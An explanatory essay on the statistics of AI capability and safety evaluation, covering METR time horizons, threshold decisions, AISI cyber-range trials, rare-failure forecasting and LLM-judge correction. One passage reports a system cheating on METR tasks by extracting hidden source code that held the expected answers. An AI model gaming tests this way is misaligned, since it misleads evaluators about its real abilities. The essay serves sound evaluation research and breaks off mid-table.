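According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR reported in late 2025 that the model had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The first horizon is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. Over those doublings, the log-odds of success fall from 1.39 (80%) to 0 (50%), so the slope is 1.39 / 3.42 = 0.41 per doubling of task length.

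The curve is shallow, predicting success on 96% of trials at one-minute tasks and 33% at 16-hour tasks. The 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish one because it would need many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to faulty tasks and modelling choices.

A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human completion time evidently leaves out much of what makes a task hard for GPT-5.

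### How far the horizon depends on the curve

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its time-horizon fit. The software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. For a strong system, most tasks are shorter than the 50% horizon, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The correction therefore reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, and it changed those of earlier systems less. The 80% horizons had generally been too low.

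The logistic curve causes a related problem even when there is no mistake. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but systems occasionally fail them. Confident wrong predictions sharply lower the likelihood, so a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

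*How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about an earlier system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it passed none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled the curve down. There were few tasks in that range, so the horizon could depend on a handful of them.

METR tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. For Opus 4.6, the estimated time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%, and METR found that most of the reasonable alternatives gave recent systems shorter 50% horizons. It then compared how well the methods predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for all systems predicted best.

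If all systems have the same slope, the ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons is also the same, so the 80% horizon adds no information once the 50% horizon is known. The Decoder concluded from Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes that the model "mainly shines on longer tasks", but the difference in slopes behind that conclusion may be mostly noise.

METR also examined the tasks and their lengths. These are the 50% horizons it obtained for Opus 4.6:

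| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, correcting for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The private tasks are the roughly 85% of the suite that METR has not published. A large drop when the public tasks are excluded could mean that the system saw those tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR attributes nearly all of the drop to RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

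Task lengths are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times were overestimated by chance, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It warns that the result is very uncertain, and that for frontier systems it can't rule out any reduction in their horizons from 0% to 60%.

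All four values in the table fall inside METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which is 5 to 66 hours according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). But the three alternatives are all lower than the published value, and resampling tasks can't correct an error that shifts the estimate in the same direction in every draw.

Some corrections raise the estimate. METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts, as ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post with published code. If the people who failed would have needed longer, the average successful time underestimates the task's length. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons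 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The estimated rate of progress changed much less, with the doubling time moving by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could cause such an error, but this couldn't be tested with the available data.

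### The edge of the task suite

A time horizon can be estimated well only if the suite contains tasks both shorter and longer than it. Lee notes that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its results set a lower limit on its ability but barely constrain the upper limit. For Claude Mythos Preview, the interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added that system to its tracker in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

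A month later, the scoring rule turned out to matter more than anything else. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the system often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
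| Leave out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as success | over 270 h | – |

The 71 hours lie outside the interval in the first row. Resampling could not have revealed this, because every resample applies the same rule. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative, so it wasn't a neutral choice. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems.

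Adding tasks extends the range but changes the quantity being estimated. When METR moved to a larger suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR's announcement says that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts a slight change in the quantity in exchange for a better suite. Costa compared the old and new horizons of seven systems. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old suite, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. At that figure, multiplying the old values by a constant would not put them on the new scale, but with only seven systems the figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6.

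METR changed its tasks again in November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task required systems to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The Newsroom America article also reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that systems remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at programming.

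Errors can also add up when people convert one index into another. Forecasters have assumed, as a rule of thumb, that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared horizons predicted this way with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. Systems reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. The predicted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured, since an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers need. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

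### Scales defined by the demands of the task

METR's approach of fixing difficulty before any system takes the test can use more than one scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* does this with 18 written rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three example items per level. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

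An LLM used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks, which gave 289,944 ratings, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. They then ran 15 LLMs on the items. For each LLM and scale, they plotted success rate against demand and derived an ability from the curve. This gives each LLM a profile of 18 abilities in the same units as the items' demands. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Its strength on the third scale doesn't compensate, whereas in a single index like the ECI that strength would raise its overall capability.

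An IRT ability depends on which other systems are in the fit. When rubrics define the levels instead, a system's profile stays the same as stronger systems appear, but it depends on the people who wrote the rubrics and on the LLM that applied them. If that LLM rated all reasoning items one level too high, every system's reasoning ability would also come out one level too high. The systems would stay in the same order, but a statement such as "this system reasons at level 4" would be wrong.

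The study's main test was whether it could predict a system's success on single items. Average scores, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, are little help with this. The researchers therefore trained a second statistical model, which they call an assessor, to make the predictions from each item's demand levels and a rating of how easily someone could guess the answer. It predicted better than assessors that used a numerical encoding of the item's text or a fine-tuned LLM, and its advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it.

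Predicting results on new benchmarks is a harder test than fitting old scores well, although the 15 LLMs came from only three families. The predictions support the demand ratings more directly than the ability profiles. An evaluator can predict a result by comparing a profile with an item's demands, as in the example with four scales, but the paper recommends the trained assessor over this method, and the assessor doesn't need the profile.

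## What must be inferred in a safety test?

A capability index or an ability profile describes how a system usually performs, but safety evaluators often need to infer things an average can't show, such as whether a system has crossed a limit or how often it could fail in a way that no test has caught yet. If another AI system graded the answers, they also need to estimate how much the grader's mistakes changed the score.

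### A score near the limit

Luettgau and colleagues imagine a benchmark on which answering more than 25% of the questions correctly would be cause for concern. A system that scores 75% is clearly over the limit. But few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% dangerous, and the scores alone are not enough to judge systems this close to the limit.

On a benchmark with 1,000 items, these scores are 249 and 251 passes. With a uniform prior on the pass rate, the probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is 48% for the first system and 54% for the second. The evidence is almost the same for both, but a rule based only on the score would restrict one system and release the other.

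Luettgau and colleagues argue for decision criteria based on probabilities. A probability doesn't settle the decision by itself, because the evaluator can make two different errors: missing a system that is over the limit, or raising a false alarm about one that is under it. In standard decision theory, restricting the system has the lower expected cost when

probability of exceeding the limit > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

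If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should act once the probability that the true pass rate exceeds the 25% limit reaches 10%. That happens at 233 passes on a 1,000-item test (23.3%) and at 20 passes on a 100-item test (20%). The smaller test leaves more doubt about the true rate, so a lower score is enough to justify caution.

An evaluator could instead restrict a system only when its whole 95% interval lies above 25%. With the Wilson interval, restriction requires at least 34 passes out of 100, and a system with a true rate of 30% would escape it 78% of the time. With 1,000 items, restriction requires at least 277 passes, and the same system would escape only 5% of the time. Developers therefore benefit from running small tests under this rule, whereas the rule based on costs penalizes them for it. A safety decision thus depends heavily on whether the evaluator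 must show that the system is over the limit or the developer must show that it is under.

Statistics can't supply the costs. It can't supply the limit either, and Luettgau and colleagues concede that a figure like 25% may be arbitrary.

### Three completed attacks, then six

Expensive tests often have only a handful of trials. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first system to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same system) completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

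The exact 95% interval for a count like this excludes only the success rates that would produce a count at least as high, or at least as low, as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time. It needs no normal approximation.

| Checkpoint | Completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Fisher's exact test compares the two counts directly. If we assigned the nine completions at random to the 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 6 would occur 37% of the time, so the doubling could easily be due to chance.

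But a p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good. With a uniform prior on each success rate, there is a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint's rate is higher. An approximate 95% interval for the improvement is −12 to 60 points, so ten runs per checkpoint are too few to distinguish a slight decline from a very large gain. AISI would need about 40 runs per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, and each run can use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that an LLM reads and writes).

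The same caution applies to equal counts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint each completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, but their true success rates could differ by about 36 percentage points in either direction.

AISI also found that the newer checkpoint completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, which the first checkpoint had been unable to do. If the first checkpoint also had ten runs there, an exact test that combines the two networks gives a p-value of 0.07. The improvement is probably real, but the rise from three to six is weak evidence for it on its own.

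For some decisions the success rate hardly matters. One genuine completion proves that a checkpoint can carry out the whole attack, so if the limit is "able to complete it at all", three successes are enough to show that the checkpoint has reached it, and no interval is needed. The rate matters more if an attacker has few chances. With five independent runs, an attacker would succeed at least once 83% of the time if the rate is 30%, but only 30% of the time if it is 7%, the bottom of the first checkpoint's interval.

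AISI also counts completed steps, which average 22 of 32 for the first checkpoint and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Step counts record partial progress that a pass-or-fail score leaves out. But ten runs of 32 steps aren't 320 independent results, because an attacker who gets stuck at one step may never reach the later ones.

More runs would narrow all these intervals, but only for these networks and this token budget. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. The networks have no active defenders, and the attacker is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and more runs on these networks would not settle the question.

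### No failures so far

Suppose a system gives no harmful answer in n independent trials. Its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate, p, may not be. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p grows. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

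upper limit ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day on a service with a million daily requests. To show that the rate is below one in a million, an evaluator needs three million trials without a failure. If one of n trials fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 / n.

With very few trials, the exact equation is better than the approximation. For example, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in AISI's set of narrower cyber tasks. If we count each task as one independent trial, the exact upper limit on its failure rate for similar tasks is 39%, whereas 3 / n gives 50%.

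The derivation assumes that trials are independent, which is often untrue in safety tests. Suppose the 1,000 clean trials were ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and 2% of all prompts make the system fail every time. A random set of 100 prompts would include none of these about 13% of the time, and the test would then show no failures even though the true failure rate is nearly seven times the supposed limit of 0.3%. If failures depend on the prompt, it is safer to set n to the number of different prompts, here 100, which gives a limit of 3%.

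The prompts must also come from the same population as the requests that users will send. Testing a model on a thousand harmless requests gives little evidence of how it will respond to people who are trying to get around its safeguards.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

A safety test that finds no failures discards information, because it treats a query that nearly caused a failure the same as one that never would. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to recover this information by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the harmful behaviour. They can estimate it by sampling many answers. If the harmful answer is one particular sentence, they can also calculate it from the system's output probabilities, even when it is far too small to show up in samples.

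They then use the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities to estimate how much worse the worst query would be in a larger set. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the top end of a distribution takes one of three forms under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues put each elicitation probability, q, on a double-logarithmic scale and assume the Gumbel form. Under that assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the worst query's −ln q by the same factor.

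In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The values of −ln q are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives the forecasts:

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability at least | −ln q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% (measured) | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% (measured) | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) | 3.1 |
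| 1 in 100,000 | 13% (forecast) | 2.0 |

The real method fits a straight line to the ten highest values rather than to two points, but the forecast still depends on very few queries. If the second measurement in the table had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the last forecast would have been 4.4% instead of 13%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. An LLM wrote 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, for two Claude systems and their base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution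 to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The Gumbel method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time and the simpler method 72% of the time, while an unbiased method would do so half the time. The Gumbel method therefore tends to overestimate, which is reassuring because a safety team would probably prefer a forecast that is too high to one that is too low.

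Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, though a system can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing an answer with the keyword.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment, which can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

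The largest deployments in these tests were 500 to 5,000 times the size of the samples. Real services handle billions of queries, and Jones and colleagues think the same line would extend that far, but nobody has checked. They leave uncertainty estimates to future work. Their method also assumes that test and deployment queries are independent draws from one distribution, and they did not study what happens when the queries change. But attackers learn which prompts work and share them, so later prompts depend on earlier ones, and ordinary users change what they ask as systems improve. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 LLMs consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and its estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, so a tail probability is nearly meaningless without a description of the prompts used to estimate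 it.

### Making rare failures common

Other methods estimate small probabilities without extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter the system's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They draw answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original system divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's failure rate is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000.

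The paper reports estimating probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. Sampling 500 answers from the original system would give no failures 95% of the time, and the evaluator could then conclude only that the failure rate was below about 0.6%. But if the original system fails in some way that the unsafe version rarely does, importance sampling with 500 samples may miss that kind of failure and underestimate the rate. The method also gives a probability for only one query at a time, so the evaluator still needs a realistic set of queries.

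*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates even smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one input in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on for six levels, the probability of reaching the sixth is one in a million, but each step only requires finding a one-in-ten event.

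The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates, because the usual measures of error don't reflect what evaluators lose by being wrong. Evaluators can miss a real failure if an estimate is too low, or waste auditing effort if it is too high. The scores are "proper", meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Evaluators can use them to compare estimation methods before relying on one for a decision about a limit.

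### When another AI system does the grading

All these calculations treat the recorded passes and failures as correct. But an LLM often does the grading, because people are too slow and expensive, and it sometimes marks correct answers as wrong or wrong answers as correct. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it marks as correct, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong.

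If the true pass rate is T, the judge's observed pass rate will on average be

observed = T × sensitivity + (1 − T) × (1 − specificity)

The first part comes from correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second from wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. Solving for T gives

T = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose a judge passes 70% of a system's answers and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.85, or 76.5%. The raw score is too low because the system gives many correct answers and the judge rejects a tenth of them. With the same judge, a system whose true rate is below 33% would get a raw score that is too high, because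 its wrongly accepted answers would outnumber its wrongly rejected ones.

The evaluator has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity by having people grade some answers that the judge has also graded. This calibration set is itself a sample, so it adds uncertainty. With n answers in the test, and m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers in the calibration set, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

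[observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − T)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + T² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Suppose the 70% came from 1,000 answers, and people graded 100 correct and 100 wrong answers for calibration. The standard error of the corrected rate is 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the raw score. The 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 70% to 83%. The raw interval, 67% to 73%, is narrower but doesn't contain the corrected estimate. Grading more answers with the judge can't bring the standard error below 2.8 points, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain.

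Most of that doubt concerns sensitivity, since most of this system's answers are correct. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the calibration set would assign about 150 of the 200 human grades to correct answers here, which would reduce the standard error to 2.9 points.

Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true pass rates. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few pass rates where the judge's two kinds of mistakes nearly cancelled out.

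However, having people grade the test directly can be just as good. If they graded 200 of the system's own answers, the standard error would be 3.0 points without a judge. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are at least about 85%, even with unlimited machine grading and a true pass rate of 50%, where the judge helps most. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

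### When the judge's errors change

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the test as in the calibration set. If a new system writes more persuasive wrong answers, the judge's specificity might fall from 0.95 to 0.85. A system with a true pass rate of 30% would then have a corrected rate of 38%.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, run a more basic check of whether a judge grades consistently when its instructions barely change. They add typos or line breaks to the instructions, or replace words with synonyms, and use an IRT model for ratings to separate the effect of wording from answer quality. A judge that fails this check is unlikely to have stable error rates. Even a judge that passes can react differently to a new system, so the evaluator should recalibrate it on that system's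 answers.

Evaluators can also correct for the judge's errors with prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo's package evalstats uses. The method takes the judge's average score and adds the average difference between the human grades and the judge's grades in the calibration set. This works well if people grade a random sample of the test answers. With an older calibration set, the estimate can be wrong even when the judge's error rates haven't changed. In the example above, if half the calibration answers were correct, the method would add only 2.5 points and estimate 72.5% instead of 76.5%. Lee and colleagues' correction doesn't have this problem, but its estimates can be noisier.

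Arawjo found that a judge's usual agreement with people does not make it safe to skip both corrections, though researchers often cite that agreement when they do. Statistical tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a judge in "substantial agreement" with people led to a false finding that looked highly significant.

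A small preference is enough to cause this. Suppose two systems both have a true pass rate of 76.5%, but the judge is biased toward the second one's style and accepts 95% of its correct answers instead of 90%. The raw scores are 70% and 74%. The judge's grades match human grades on more than 90% of each system's answers, but with a few thousand answers from each, the false gap is highly statistically significant. Arawjo's package corrects the comparison but requires at least 15 human grades.

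Grading errors distort results most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge looks for harmful answers, with the same sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95, and the true failure rate is 0.1%. The judge flags 5.1% of all answers, and about 98% of its flags are false alarms. The correction recovers 0.1% only if the evaluator knows the specificity almost exactly. If the evaluator estimated it as 0.96 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 1.3%. It's better to use the judge as a filter and have people check every answer it flags. This would remove the false alarms but still miss the 10% of harmful answers that the judge doesn't flag.

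### A laboratory trial with nine successes

A safety evaluator may care less about what an AI system can do alone than about what it helps people do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

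Hong and colleagues specified their main estimand in advance as the difference between the groups in the share of people who complete all three core tasks. They counted anyone who dropped out as not completing them. In the LLM group, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A one-sided Fisher's exact test for a benefit from LLMs gave a p-value of 0.76.

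This result gives no evidence that LLMs helped people finish the sequence, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than expected. At the internet group's observed success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

More people succeeded at the individual tasks. In the LLM group, 68.8% successfully grew cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions (p = 0.025), but that comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers randomized group assignment but not attendance. The LLM group also did better at four of the five tasks and had more people reach each of the 22 tracked steps except one.

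After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks. The model partially pools the effect of LLMs across tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success on a typical new task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that LLMs help.

The two analyses don't contradict each other. The first is about completing a whole sequence, while the second is about succeeding at one task and so can draw on far more successes. The first is better protected against wishful analysis because the researchers committed to it before seeing the data. The second depends on a model they chose afterwards, although they chose it by how well it predicted withheld results, and other models gave similar pooled estimates. The second also generalizes to new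 tasks from only five, so its result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of effects across tasks. It supports a modest benefit as the most likely explanation, but doesn't establish one.

A safety decision may depend on how much LLMs help, rather than on whether they help at all. Suppose a government would act if LLMs at least doubled a novice's chance of success at such a task. If the model's estimate follows a roughly log-normal distribution, which fits the published figures, the probability that LLMs help this much is about 13%. Though small, this is above the 10% threshold for someone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. The calculation applies only to the LLMs of mid-2025 and to novices with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from the most advanced systems.

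## Does a statistical model show what a benchmark measures?

A narrow interval around a score means that another evaluator who repeats the test in the same way will probably get a similar number, but it doesn't mean that the score measures programming skill, reasoning or harmlessness. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about the property it is supposed to measure.

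In *Position*, Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators can't avoid the issue by reporting only simple scores, and they call for a theory of capability behind every evaluation. Anyone who treats an 80% pass rate as evidence that a system can program has already assumed something about what that ability is and how it leads to passes. Jo and Wilson contrast this with software that detects a rare disease. Its purpose is clear, so evaluators know to count missed cases and false alarms. They also know that plain accuracy would be misleading, because software that never reports the disease is right almost every time. A general-purpose system has no such single purpose, and one MMLU-Pro question may require recall, language comprehension and several types of reasoning.

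### Theories of capability

Most published scores rest on classical test theory, which dates from the early 20th century:

observed score = true score + random error

The error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score, so the average over many equivalent tests would approach the true score. In practice, evaluators average the results on all items, which assumes, unlike IRT, that every item is equally informative.

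Skill-mastery models, which psychometricians call cognitive diagnostic models, replace the single number with a list of skills that a system has or lacks. A table specifies which skills each item requires. For example, the question "3 + 4 − 1" requires addition and subtraction. A system can still answer an item incorrectly despite having the required skills, or guess correctly without them.

The evaluator also has to decide how skills combine. Suppose the chance of a slip is 5%, the chance of a lucky guess is 10%, and a system can add but not subtract. If an item requires both skills, the system passes it 10% of the time. If either skill is enough, it passes 95% of the time. A 95% pass rate therefore implies that a system has both skills under the first rule, but perhaps only one under the second.

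Bayesian skill networks, which come from tutoring software, add links between skills, and the evaluator has to choose these links. For example, if long division depends on subtraction, success at long division raises the probability that the system can subtract, even if no item tests subtraction alone.

Some theories for human tests also use response times. An AI system's response time often depends on hardware and server load, so Jo and Wilson suggest modelling how much computation the system uses to answer and adjusting for such factors.

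### Errors that don't average out

These theories treat whatever they leave unexplained as random error. Jo and Wilson argue that this is often wrong for AI systems, because the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context can shift results in a consistent direction. They extend the classical equation to

observed result = capability on the item + wording effect + settings effect + context effect + random error

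Zhang and colleagues found a 3.4-point gap on IFEval between greedy decoding and random sampling for the same LLM. The gap comes from the decoding setting, so repeating the test under one setting would never reveal it.

Wording effects would average out if each item's wording were an independent draw from all the natural ways to ask the question. But one team usually writes all the items, in one style. Suppose a system would pass 76% of the 200 invented programming problems on average over all natural wordings, but the team's style happens to suit it and raises its score to 80%. The usual 95% interval, 74.5% to 85.5%, contains 76%. With 2,000 problems in the same style, the interval narrows to 78.2% to 81.8% and excludes the true value, 76%.

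Evaluators can reduce this bias by testing several wordings of each question. But if one LLM writes all the paraphrases, they may share a style too, so the choice of paraphraser is also an assumption. The size of the problem varies as well. In Neuhof and Benjamini's MMLU results, wording mattered much less than subject.

An average can also stay nearly constant while the scores on individual items change. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark items. Across 32 comparisons, the average score typically changed by less than one point, but the score on the average item moved nearly seven points up or down. Some of that movement could be ordinary variation between trials, which would also cancel out in the average.

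### Four analyses of the same systems

Jo and Wilson tested how much the choice of theory matters. They ran seven open LLMs from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks, four from BIG-Bench Hard and four from LMEntry, a set of elementary language tasks. Each question had several wordings. They analysed the LLMs' performance with classical test theory, IRT, a skill-mastery model and a Bayesian skill network.

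Average scores and IRT mostly ranked the systems in the same order, but IRT separated some systems that the averages could not, and used fewer questions. IRT also gave one Qwen system a lower estimated ability on a sarcasm-recognition task than on a word-category task, even though its accuracy was the same on both, because the sarcasm questions were easier. Comparing these ability estimates is meaningful only if both tasks' difficulties are on a common scale.

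The two skill models gave different estimates of social reasoning. Several systems did badly at recommending films, and in the skill-mastery model only lower social-reasoning estimates could account for this. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge, which could account for some of the failures, so its social-reasoning estimates were markedly higher. A developer trying to fix the weakness would work on different things depending on which analysis they read.

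The experiment shows that a skill estimate can depend heavily on the list of skills the evaluator starts with. It doesn't show which explanation is correct, because Jo and Wilson assigned skills to tasks themselves, as an illustration, and nobody knows these systems' true skills.

They propose that evaluators publish an Evaluation Card that answers four questions:

- What should a higher score mean?
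- Do the tasks have an underlying structure, such as a set of skills?
- Which sources of systematic variation does the evaluation average over, and which does it hold fixed?
- Do the conclusions survive under other plausible theories of capability?

The last question is the most useful, because an evaluator can answer the other three carefully and still choose a theory that determines the result. It also takes the most work to answer, because IRT needs item parameters and skill models need a defensible map from items to skills.

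### From a score to a claim

Validity theory breaks the path from a score to a conclusion into steps, each with its own conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this approach from educational testing. These are four of their steps:

| Step | What the evaluator infers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Expected error on similar items | The items played no part in building the system, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough |
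| Extrapolation | Performance on other relevant benchmarks | Results hold up on related problems and under other scoring rules |
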